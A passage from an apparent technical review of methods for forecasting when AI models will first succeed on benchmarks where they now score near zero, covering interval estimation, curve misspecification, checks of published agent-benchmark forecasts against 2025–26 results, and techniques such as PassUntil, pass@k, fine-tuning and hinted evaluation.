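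*Error propagation* gives a similar interval by formula. The forecaster works out how far the forecast moves when each measured score changes slightly, multiplies that by the score's standard error, and combines the results. For the power law in the running example, the standard error of the first success is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(x^*) \approx \frac{1}{\ln 5}\sqrt{\frac{(x^*-1)^2}{k_1} + \frac{(x^*)^2}{k_2}}.$$

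Here $x^*$ is the forecast in decades, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of successes by the smaller and the larger model. The 5 is the factor by which the score grows per decade. Each $1/k$ appears because a success rate based on $k$ rare successes has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$.

Suppose each model makes 200,000 attempts, or 4,000 at each of the 50 tasks, and succeeds at exactly its true rate. The smaller model then has 20 successes and the larger has 100. The forecast of 3.29 decades has a standard error of 0.38, so its 95% interval is ± 0.74, or 2.55 to 4.03. A bootstrap of the same counts gives about 2.7 to 4.2. With ten times as many attempts, the interval shrinks to ± 0.23.

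A forecaster who had chosen a different curve would get a different interval from the same counts.

| Curve | Interval with 200,000 attempts per model (decades) | Interval with 2 million attempts per model (decades) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.55 to 4.03 | 3.06 to 3.53 |
| Probit | 2.99 to 4.78 | 3.60 to 4.17 |
| Minus-log-score | 3.41 to 5.50 | 4.13 to 4.79 |

With 200,000 attempts, the three intervals overlap substantially, and the power law's interval includes the probit forecast of 3.89 decades. With 2 million attempts, the power law's interval excludes the forecasts of both other curves. It also excludes the forecasts from power laws whose exponent changes at $x = 2$, which are 2.65 decades if the exponent doubles and 4.58 if it halves.

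The extra attempts are not evidence against any of these curves, because the curves all pass through the same two success rates and the attempts only measure those rates more precisely. The only exception is a break gradual enough to bend the curve before $x = 1$. In compute, the power law's interval with 2 million attempts spans a factor of about 3, while the three intervals together span a factor of about 54.

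Every repetition of the bootstrap fits the same type of curve on the same axis and draws on the same AI models, so it cannot include a model trained by a method that nobody has tried yet. It also takes each score as the testers measured it, with whatever prompts, tools and grading rules they used. Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that ordinary statistical intervals are valid only if the forecaster has specified the right class of statistical model. They add that bootstrapping often does not suit modern machine learning because training takes a long time and data are limited.

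### How distance magnifies an error in the slope

A small error in the slope grows into a large forecast error far from the data. The next table shows the power law extended from the 20 and 100 successes.

| Decades above the smaller model | Forecast score | 95% interval for the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.04% to 0.06% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.14% to 0.45% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.43% to 3.6% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 1.4% to 29% |

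The interval extends a factor of 1.2 either side of the forecast at the larger model, and a factor of 4.6 three orders of magnitude further on.

Slope errors also make the interval for a first success lopsided. With these counts, growth per decade could plausibly be from about 3.1-fold to 8.1-fold. If the larger model's rate is exactly 0.05%, the score still has to grow fortyfold. With 8.1-fold growth, the first success comes at 2.77 decades, about half a decade earlier than the central forecast. With 3.1-fold growth, it comes at 4.27, almost a decade later. The bootstrap interval reaches further to the right than to the left because the forecaster divides by the slope, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result.

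Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe the same effect for forecasts of loss. They fit a power law to simulated training runs and show that the 90% band widens with distance on the logarithmic axis. Even that band assumes that the power law is correct and that the forecaster knows the limit the loss approaches. Estimating the limit adds more uncertainty, and a change in the training method or data can change the curve itself.

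In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters and estimated the scaling law several times, each time from a separate sample of 128 runs. The estimates agreed near the data, and the laws extrapolated well over roughly a tenfold range. Further out, the estimates spread far apart because they implied very different limits.

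Lourie and colleagues also compared two places to put a language model's normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal signals at a steady scale. The design with normalisation after each block eventually came out ahead if each design was assumed to have its own limit, but the design with normalisation before each block stayed ahead if both were assumed to share one. The two assumptions predicted a held-out larger model about equally well. A developer who saw the interval from only one fit would not have known that the assumption determined which design won.

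### A narrow interval around the wrong answer

*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025) explains how a general statistical result about using the wrong form applies to Bayesian methods, which start from a prior probability for each parameter value and update it with data. If the form is right, then under standard conditions the updated probabilities concentrate around the true parameter values as data accumulate. If it is wrong, they concentrate around the values that bring the form closest to the truth. The interval narrows in both cases, so its width does not show whether the form is right.

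In a small simulation, White and colleagues fitted a straight line to data generated from a sine wave plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. The 95% interval for the fit narrowed as the number of data points rose from 15 to 50 to 250, even though a straight line cannot match a sine wave.

The running example shows the same effect. Suppose the true curve is the probit, with the first success at 3.89 decades, and a forecaster fits a power law. The forecaster's 95% interval would contain the true answer only about 65% of the time with 200,000 attempts per model, and about 0.1% of the time with 2 million. More attempts make the interval less reliable because they reduce the random error that had kept it wide enough to include the true answer.

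Forecasters can sometimes tell that they have chosen the wrong curve. White and colleagues list two warning signs: intervals that miss the observed data too often, and errors that fall mostly on one side of the curve. On the sine wave, a plot of the errors would clearly show that a line was wrong. But a two-parameter curve through two points fits both exactly, so there are no errors to plot. Adding scores from more weak models would produce some errors, but the smooth curves differ so little over that range that the errors would look much the same for all of them.

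White and colleagues also test a method that chooses the parameters' probabilities by how well the resulting predictions match the data. In their examples, it gave more realistic intervals than the standard method. But it widens the interval when the model visibly misfits the data, so it would help little if every candidate curve fits the near-zero scores.

### Six routes to a forecast

Few forecasters have published intervals for AI benchmarks early enough for anyone to check them. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did so for three benchmarks of AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. The newest model in their data came out in December 2024, and their main forecasts were for January 2026.

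They first compared six ways to forecast benchmark scores. Each starts from either a model's release date or its training compute, with compute adjusted for models trained on more data than is compute-efficient. Two fit a sigmoid directly from date or compute to the score. The other four fit a straight line from date or compute to an intermediate measure of general capability, then a sigmoid from that measure to the score.

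One intermediate measure is PC-1, the first principal component of a model's scores on other benchmarks, as in Ruan and colleagues' method. The other is the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers and choose the better one. The rating depends on how often users prefer the model to its rivals.

The goal was to predict the best model available at a given time. The straight lines and the direct sigmoids therefore use only frontier models, meaning models that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had beaten. The sigmoids from PC-1 or Elo to the score use all the models, which assumes that frontier models follow the same relationship as the rest.

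Pimpale and colleagues backtested the routes on 38 models and the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. For each group after the first, they fitted each route to all earlier groups and predicted that group's scores. The table gives the root mean square error for frontier models, where 0.1 is ten percentage points.

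| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The largest error is 2.4 times the smallest, although every route ends with a sigmoid. Using Elo reduced the error for forecasts from release date but increased it for forecasts from compute, so whether an intermediate measure helps depends on the input it is combined with.

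These results are only a rough guide to which route is best, because each group had few frontier models and some of the test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues say they therefore have little evidence about how well the routes work over longer periods, such as the year or more their real forecasts had to cover.

Some near-zero scores in the data probably had little to do with ability. Qwen2.5-72B has the highest Elo rating in the leaderboard table but scored 1% on the hardest MATH problems. Qwen2-72B, the previous model in the same family, scored 38%. Most likely, the grading software could not read the newer model's answers. A bootstrap would treat that 1% as a genuine measurement.

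For the agent benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues used release date to predict Elo, and Elo to predict score. This method had come second in the backtest, but its data were public, whereas most leading developers no longer disclose training compute and many models lack some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Of the three agent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from real Python projects, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. RE-Bench is scored so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a human expert.

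Agents' scores depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and extra computing time to improve a model's performance. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts where they could. For the low-elicitation forecast, they tested 17 models with one simple set of tools and a limit of 50 messages per task. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best results on public leaderboards. On RE-Bench, they had scores for only eight models, from testers who had put little effort into elicitation, so they made only a low-elicitation forecast.

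The Cybench forecast started from scores close to zero. With the simple tools, the models with Elo ratings scored between 2.5% (one task in 40) and 20%. Two other models solved no tasks, but they had no Elo ratings, so the fit could not include them.

Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey gives the best scores by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score by the end of 2025 |
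|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The best scores are most comparable with the high-elicitation forecasts. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was six points too high, and the one for Cybench was 16 points too low. The best RE-Bench score was far above the forecast, but that forecast was for models tested with little elicitation.

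Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would reach 90% on the first two benchmarks and a score of 1 on RE-Bench. They used 10,000 bootstrap samples to make 95% intervals for these dates.

| Target | Central forecast | 95% interval | When models reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | By 7 April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench, high elicitation | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | February 2026, on 37 of the 40 tasks |
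| 1 on RE-Bench, low elicitation | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | By the end of 2025, on five of the seven tasks |

The result for SWE-bench Verified fell within the forecast interval. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% at its highest effort setting, averaged over five trials, according to the reference page *SWE-bench*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 7 April, close to the central forecast. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that the scores in the system card are Anthropic's own and that nobody had independently verified them.

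The good timing was partly luck. The fitted curve rose from 87% in January to 90% in March, but the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February. A forecaster checking the curve that month would have had good reason to think it overestimated the pace of progress. Mythos Preview then scored 13 points higher than Opus 4.6.

The interval for Cybench narrowly failed. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, published two months before the interval begins, gives an average score of 93% with one attempt per task, which is above the target. Anthropic had not run three of the 40 tasks, and if those count as failures, the score is 86%, which is below the target. With 30 attempts per task, the model solved every task that Anthropic ran.

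The RE-Bench result fell within the forecast interval, but that interval is almost eight years wide, so this is weak evidence that the method works. AI reached the target about a year before the central forecast. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13, but on only five of the seven tasks. It would have to average at least 0.68 on the other two for its score on the full benchmark to reach 1.

Three results are too few to judge whether a method's 95% intervals are reliable. Even if each interval had a 95% chance of containing the true date and the errors were independent, at least one of the three would miss 14% of the time. But the errors aren't independent, because all three forecasts rely on a trend in Elo by release date. If Elo ratings had risen faster than expected, all three dates would have come earlier than forecast.

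The widths of the intervals are also weak evidence of how well anyone understood the curves. RE-Bench has the widest interval largely because it had the fewest data points and its scores were far from the target. Fitting the same kind of curve to more models would have narrowed the interval, even if the curve was wrong.

### Separating curve shape from training and elicitation

A forecast can miss because the curve has the wrong shape, because developers find better training methods, or because testers get more out of the same models through better elicitation. When a forecast goes from date to Elo rating and then from Elo to benchmark score, a forecaster can partly separate these causes by putting a new model's actual Elo into the fitted sigmoid. If the sigmoid then gives the right score, the error came from the line between date and Elo; otherwise it came from the sigmoid's shape or from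 elicitation. This check is imperfect because, as Pimpale and colleagues caution, an Elo rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool, which changes over time.

The misses are also small enough that better elicitation could account for both. On the log-odds scale, which makes gaps at different score levels easier to compare, the Cybench forecast fell short by 0.85 and the RE-Bench forecast by 0.99 (using the ceiling of 1.67 that Pimpale and colleagues assumed). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a larger gap of 1.2 on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored about 33% with the simple tools and 62% with the best public set-up. The model was the same, so better elicitation explains that whole difference.

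It is a plausible explanation in both cases. Pimpale and colleagues noted that developers had put far less effort into elicitation on Cybench than on SWE-bench Verified, so even the high-elicitation forecast for Cybench was based on weakly elicited scores. By late 2025, Anthropic was testing its models on Cybench in a version of Linux equipped with professional hacking tools, according to its report on Claude Opus 4.5. The simple set-up had offered only two command-line tools and a file editor.

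Elicitation was probably not the only cause, though. In Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 scores 79% on Cybench and Opus 4.6 scores 93%, a rise of about 1.3 in log-odds within a few months. The high-elicitation forecast was for a rise of about 1.5 over most of 2026. Anthropic describes the same tools in its reports on both models, so the improvement most likely came from the models themselves.

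Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too low, because almost all the models in their data predated the training of models to reason at length before answering. A bootstrap of that data could not account for the effect of this new approach.

The SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high, which faster progress does not explain. The assumed ceiling may be part of the reason. Pimpale and colleagues set it at 100%, but Epoch AI cites separate analyses suggesting that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty. Suppose a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling passes through scores of 20% and 62% and reaches 87% in January 2026. A curve through the same two scores with a 94% ceiling would reach 84% on that date, which removes about half of the error.

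But a forecaster could easily have set the ceiling too low. Together, the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had solved 87% of the problems at least once. A forecaster who used 87% as the ceiling would have predicted that scores would never reach 90%, and would have been proved wrong within months. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90% by the end of 2025 and suggested that the reason might just be chance.

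### Human forecasts for the same year

Epoch AI's review covers a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the survey and recruited most of the participants through its newsletter and social media. Participants could draw on anything they knew, including new training methods and developers' incentives. The table shows their median forecasts for five benchmarks and, in the last column, how often participants' 80% intervals contained the final score.

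| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Best score by the end of 2025 | 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median participant forecast 88% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on Cybench, close to the fitted curves' high-elicitation forecasts of 87% and 66%, so their errors were almost the same. The reasons seem to have differed. Based on participants' explanations, Epoch AI thinks many underestimated Cybench because they did not extrapolate the trend, or because they expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores rise quickly once they reach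 the steep part of an S-curve, which is close to the assumption behind the fitted sigmoid.

People did much better on RE-Bench, where their median of 1.1 was close to the final 1.13. This comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, since they were predicting the best score by any method, while the curve was predicting scores with little elicitation. Some participants also ignored the shape of the scale and forecast scores above 1.82, the theoretical maximum that Epoch AI calculates for the benchmark.

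FrontierMath is the closest case to forecasting from near zero, because the best published score was 2% when the survey opened. OpenAI then announced a score of about 24% for its o3 model, and participants raised their forecasts. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. The accurate overall median of 40% therefore combines early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high.

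The starting score was also uncertain. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while the highest score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%. The final result of 40.7% came from Epoch AI's tests, so forecasters who extrapolated from 24% were mixing two ways of running the benchmark.

Averaged over the five benchmarks, the participants' 80% intervals contained the actual result 81% of the time. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because fewer than two in five of those who answered each question gave an interval. Many people were also forecasting the same five outcomes, so their intervals are far from hundreds of independent tests. A single surprise, such as the rapid progress on Cybench, made a large share of the intervals miss together.

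## Measuring models below the floor to narrow the choice of curve

Weak models can differ in ability even when they all score zero. To measure the difference, a forecaster can give each model thousands of attempts, calculate the probability it assigns to the correct answer, train it briefly on the task, or show it part of a solution. The forecaster then has to convert that measurement into a score on the original benchmark, which requires another assumption about the shape of the curve relating the two.

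### Sampling until a success

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a method called PassUntil, in which a model keeps answering a task until $r$ of its answers pass. The estimated success rate is $r/K$, where $K$ is the number of attempts. Easy tasks finish quickly, so most of the attempts go to the hard ones. Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 1 or 2 and stop after 100,000 attempts, which lets them detect success rates of around one in 100,000.

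In the running example, the smaller model needs 10,000 attempts on average for each success. Running that many is affordable for short answers but not for long agent tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a cyber-attack simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so 10,000 attempts would cost at least $30 million.

Stopping at a success also biases the estimate upwards, because a lucky early success raises it more than an unlucky late one lowers it. With $r = 1$, the average of $1/K$ is about 0.092% when the true rate is 0.01%, and about 0.38% when it is 0.05%. If the 50 tasks are equally hard, a power law through these averages predicts the first success at 2.2 decades instead of 3.29. The formula $(r-1)/(K-1)$ removes the bias but needs at least two successes per task.

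Hu and colleagues extrapolate with the minus-log-score form, using the number of parameters in place of compute. PassUntil makes low scores measurable, but the forecaster still has to assume a curve. In the running example, the minus-log-score form gave the latest first success of the four accelerating curves.

They tested it on two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, trained on different data. They forecast the largest model's scores from those of the smaller models, fitting either one curve to the whole benchmark or a separate curve to each problem. The tasks were programming (HumanEval), working out dates, and naming films from emoji.

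| Task | Actual score | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji films, second series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the per-problem forecast for the first series, which was off by 0.05% of the true value. The same method missed by 19% on the emoji task, so the best result is partly luck. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one and, with training data scaled in proportion, about 2.6 times the compute. Over that distance in the running example, the power law and the minus-log-score form differ by 9%, so we cannot tell from errors of this size which curve is right.

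The small models solved some problems too rarely for Hu and colleagues to fit a curve to the success rates, so they used the models' loss on the correct answer instead. They estimated from easier problems how loss relates to success rate, forecast the largest model's loss on each hard problem, and converted that loss to a success rate. This works only if the relation is the same for hard problems as for easy ones.

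The minus-log-score form did worse on eight tasks that ask a model to pick up deliberately unnatural patterns from a few examples. On five of them, scores rose increasingly faster than it predicted. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the curves for those tasks were incomplete. Each task had only 20 questions, but the result matters for safety because the form would have predicted success too late.

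Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may have more than one internal route to an answer, and that a route that starts out worse can improve faster and overtake the others. Suppose that, in the running example, one route follows the minus-log-score form and reaches 2% at 4.46 decades. A second route succeeds only 0.0006% of the time in the larger model, but its minus-log score falls by 40% per decade, so it reaches 2% at 3.19 decades. In the larger model, this second route would produce only about one in 80 successes, so even thousands of attempts would hardly reveal it. A two-route curve fitted Hu and colleagues' data better, but they did not look for the routes inside the models.

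PassUntil also needs tasks on which guessing scores zero. On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing passes after four attempts on average.

### Several attempts per task

A related approach uses *pass@k*, the score when any success in $k$ attempts counts, which lifts weak models off the floor. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied how it changes with compute in the Pythia series, eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The public series includes versions of each model saved partway through training, which together cover about five decades of compute. Schaeffer and colleagues tested these versions on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. Their curve is the minus-log-score form with a ceiling:

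$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) = E(k) + \frac{B(k)}{C^{\alpha(k)}}.$$

All three parameters depend on $k$. On GSM8K, the fitted $E$ is about 2 for a single attempt, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the score above 14%. With 100 attempts, $E$ is close to zero and the ceiling disappears. The exponent $\alpha$ rises from about 0.12 for one attempt to 0.375 for 10,000, so scores improve faster with compute when models get more attempts.

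Extra attempts did not make long-range forecasts reliable. To predict the score of the Pythia model trained with the most compute, Schaeffer and colleagues needed a smaller-compute model within a factor of about 100 of its compute for one or 100 attempts, and within a factor of about 30 for 10,000 attempts. The best forecasts for one or 100 attempts were still off by about 10% in the negative log of the score. If the true score is 2%, an error of that size gives a forecast of about 1.4% or 3.0%.

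A forecast of pass@100 still has to be converted into a forecast of pass@1. Krajewski and colleagues connect the two with a formula in which the negative log of the pass rate is a power law in both compute and the number of attempts, $k$, with an extra term that lets the effect of $k$ depend on compute. They fitted it to HumanEval results with up to 32 attempts and up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and it predicted the remaining results with an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

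The formula is less plausible near the floor. If all tasks are equally hard, the larger model in the running example has a minus-log score of 7.60 with one attempt, 5.30 with ten and 3.02 with 100. The first tenfold increase in attempts lowers the score by 30% and the second by 43%. Under a power law, the two percentages would be equal. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the standard methods of fitting pass@k curves also have statistical flaws that make predictions less accurate, especially when data are limited.

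The choice of $k$ can change which model looks better. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven near-zero models on Humanity's Last Exam by average score and by pass@k. Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings was 0.62 at $k = 5$ but only 0.05 at $k = 50$. On AIME, the two rankings were the same up to $k = 50$. A forecaster who compares weak models by pass@k may therefore be measuring something other than the models' chance of succeeding in one attempt.

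### The likelihood of a correct solution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so an evaluator can calculate the probability of a particular worked solution even if the model never produces it. If a solution is 100 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 50%, the whole solution has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. The evaluator can calculate this with one pass through the text, although it is far too small to measure by sampling.

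This number is hard to convert into a score. Hu and colleagues point out that most problems have many correct solutions, so a model's probability of success can be far higher than its probability of writing one particular solution. The forecaster has to assume a curve linking these two probabilities, in place of one linking compute directly to score. The two-stage forecast for Delphi used a sigmoid for this link, and results from weak models were not enough to determine where it started to rise.

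Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law with a limit to relate the negative log of the average probability of the reference solutions to the negative log of pass@k. Its parameters were far more stable than those of the compute curve, and hardly changed when the largest fitted model had 100,000 times less compute than the target. That is encouraging, but the forecasts were only about as accurate as the ones from compute. The power law also takes the new model's own probability of the reference solutions as its input, so a developer planning a model would have to forecast that probability first. This adds an error that the parameters' stability does not reflect.

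### Fine-tuning on different amounts of task data

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it lets weaker models get off the floor, and that more data moves the starting point further. They plot scores against pretraining loss and model the rise as a flat line followed by a straight slope:

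$$\text{score} = A\max(E - \ell, 0) + B.$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss, $B$ is the score on the flat part, $A$ is the slope, and $E$ is the loss at which scores begin to rise, called the "point of emergence". The forecast takes four steps.

1. Save a weak model at several points during its pretraining, to get versions with different losses.
2. Fine-tune each version separately on several different amounts of task data.
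3. Fit one formula for how the point of emergence depends on the number of examples $D$: $E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + c$.
4. Extend this formula down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, and read off the point of emergence without fine-tuning.

This method requires an assumption about how $E$ changes as the fine-tuning data shrink, instead of one about how scores rise with compute. The new assumption also affects the predictions, which generally got worse when Snell and colleagues replaced $\ln D$ with $D$. They could make this comparison only because they already had the right answers, which someone forecasting a new capability would not know.

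Snell and colleagues tested the formula with OpenLLaMA models on four benchmarks. They fitted it to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the true point of emergence (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). They then removed the strongest versions of the small model to see how early they could have made a successful forecast.

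| Benchmark | Compute at emergence, as a multiple of the largest fitted model's | Distance (decades) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2.3 | 0.36 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 | 0.28 |

These distances are much shorter than the 2.3 decades between the larger model in the running example and the earliest first success on any of the example's smooth curves. But the models in these tests were at or near the floor, so the tests are more relevant here than most backtests of scaling laws.

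Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody can check, because Meta released no Llama 2 model of the required size. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored 0.04% and the one with 70 billion scored 0.16%. Using their formula, they predicted emergence at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Because this interval comes from a single curve, it leaves out uncertainty about the curve's form. The forecast point was also only about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model. They count an error of 0.1 nats as a success in their other tests, but at this scale it could change the required model size by a factor of two or three.

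The point of emergence also differs from the first success. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training data scores 2.6%, or more than one success in 50 tasks on average. A fine-tuned model can learn to do this without learning any mathematics, so Snell and colleagues added a term that lets fine-tuning raise the flat part of the curve. They do not know why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence, and they warn that the approach may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

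### Hints from a worked solution

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the benchmark easier by giving models hints, and they increase the amount of help in small steps. The hint level $H$ is zero on the original benchmark. They try three kinds of hint.

- **Truncation** puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. At $H = 0.4$, the model sees the first 40%.
- **Masking** puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides randomly chosen words. At $H = 0.4$, 60% of the words are hidden.
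- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence every token. A model gives each possible next token a number, called a logit, which determines its probability. The method adds $H$ times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the Delphi series on GSM8K, and four families of post-trained models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3) on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. Each post-trained family had five or six models, and for these they used the number of parameters in place of compute. GSM8K comes with worked solutions. For the other two benchmarks, leading models wrote solutions, and the researchers kept the correct ones and had a model remove the final answer. They found only six solutions out of 2,360 that still revealed the answer.

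Hints raised even very weak models above the floor. With half the words hidden, every Delphi model from $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP upwards scored above 7%, whereas all models below $10^{22}$ FLOP scored 0.5% to 2% without hints. Scores rose smoothly with the hint level, and larger models mostly scored higher than smaller ones.

### The floored sigmoid

The forecast comes from one formula for both scale and hint level, which van Adrichem and colleagues call the floored sigmoid:

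$$p(x,H) = \max\Big(F,\; L + (A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 x + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\Big).$$

Here $x$ is the logarithm of compute or of the number of parameters, $A$ is the ceiling and $L$ is the lower limit of the S-curve. The floor term $F$ holds the predicted score constant until the S-curve rises above it. The forecaster fits all six parameters to the weak models' scores at every hint level, then sets $H = 0$ to predict a stronger model's score without hints.

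In this formula, raising the hint level $H$ by one has the same effect as adding $\beta_2/\beta_1$ decades of compute, whatever the size of the model. On a plot of scale against hint level, lines of equal score are therefore straight and parallel.

Suppose the larger model in the running example reaches 2% at a hint level of 0.46 and the smaller model does so at 0.66. A decade of compute then replaces 0.20 of hint. The larger model needs another $0.46/0.20 = 2.3$ decades to reach 2% without help, so the first success comes at 3.3 decades. This calculation doesn't depend on the S-curve, but it assumes that the contour stays straight down to $H = 0$. If a decade replaced only 0.10 of hint below a level of 0.23, the first success would come at 4.45 decades. The range from 3.3 to 4.45 decades is almost the same as that between the power law and the minus-log-score form, but the uncertainty is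 now about how the contour bends instead of how the score curve bends.

The contours bend in places. For Delphi, the largest departures from the formula are near the floor, where a forecast of a first success has to start. The masking contours flatten there across the smaller models.

### How well the hinted forecasts did

Across the families and benchmarks, forecasts of the largest model's score that used hints had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 points for a plain sigmoid fitted to the scores without hints. A simple average of the masking and truncation forecasts beat the plain sigmoid in 17 of 19 comparisons.

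The plain sigmoid overshot in some fits and undershot in others. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, its forecast for the 32-billion-parameter model was 88.2 points too high, while the average of the hinted forecasts was off by 3.0 points. On Delphi, it overshot when fitted to the three smallest models. Fitted to all models up to $10^{20}$ FLOP, its forecast was 13 points too low for the $10^{23}$ FLOP model, which scored 25.9%. Adding models up to $10^{22}$ FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. Near the floor, changing which models are in the fit can therefore change the forecast from rapid success to almost none.

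Logit mixing gave the best result on Delphi. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the full solution in its prompt. The floored sigmoid, fitted to models with at most $10^{20}$ FLOP, predicted the $10^{23}$ FLOP model's score to within 3 points. This is an extrapolation across a factor of 1,000 in compute, about as far as the smooth curves in the running example have to extrapolate. It is the strongest evidence so far that measurements on models at the floor can support a long-range forecast.

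The accuracy depended on averaging over repeated training runs. With three runs at every compute budget below $10^{23}$ FLOP, the logit-mixing forecasts had a mean error of 3.3 points across nine sets of fitted models. With only the original run at each budget, the mean error was 10.2 points. A developer would therefore have to pay for extra small training runs as well as extra tests.

Masking and truncation were less reliable separately. In extrapolations beyond a tenfold increase in compute on Delphi, forecasts from masking were much too low and those from truncation were much too high. Their average did well because the errors partly cancelled, but they may not cancel on another benchmark. The gap between the two forecasts may be more useful than their average, because it indicates how much the forecast depends on the type of hint.

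Weak models also have to be able to use the help. Delphi models below $10^{22}$ FLOP scored at most 12% under truncation, even when given the entire solution up to the final answer. Logit mixing avoids this problem, but with it the smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than the larger ones on AIME at intermediate hint levels. Their next-token predictions were less confident, so the teacher had more influence on their output. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely fixed this and cut the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but van Adrichem and colleagues chose that correction after seeing the problem.

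They chose the floored sigmoid after looking at results from whole model families, including the large models they later held out, which makes the tests somewhat easier than a real forecast. Delphi is also the only one of the five families that its developers built as a series with a single data recipe.

The method is less suited to predicting the first success than to predicting a sizeable score. On Delphi, the fitted floor was 2.5%, which is 1.25 solved tasks on a 50-task benchmark. The formula therefore predicts more than one solved task for even the weakest model, although the measured scores were at most 2%. The main results also exclude families in which every model scored zero, because van Adrichem and colleagues considered those forecasts trivial. A safety team would want to know how often the method wrongly predicts success for such families.

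Hints also only work for tasks that someone has already solved. Van Adrichem and colleagues used 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, keeping only those for which they could generate a correct solution. This is manageable when forecasting a small developer's next model, since stronger models can write the solutions, but people would have to write them for tasks that no existing model can do. The study used only questions that a model answers in a single response, and none of its tests involved agents or dangerous capabilities.

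### Why giving away answers at random does not help

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried a deliberately useless hint. With probability $H$, the test returns the correct answer, and otherwise the model answers as usual. If the model's score without hints is $a$, the new score is

$$H + (1-H)a.$$

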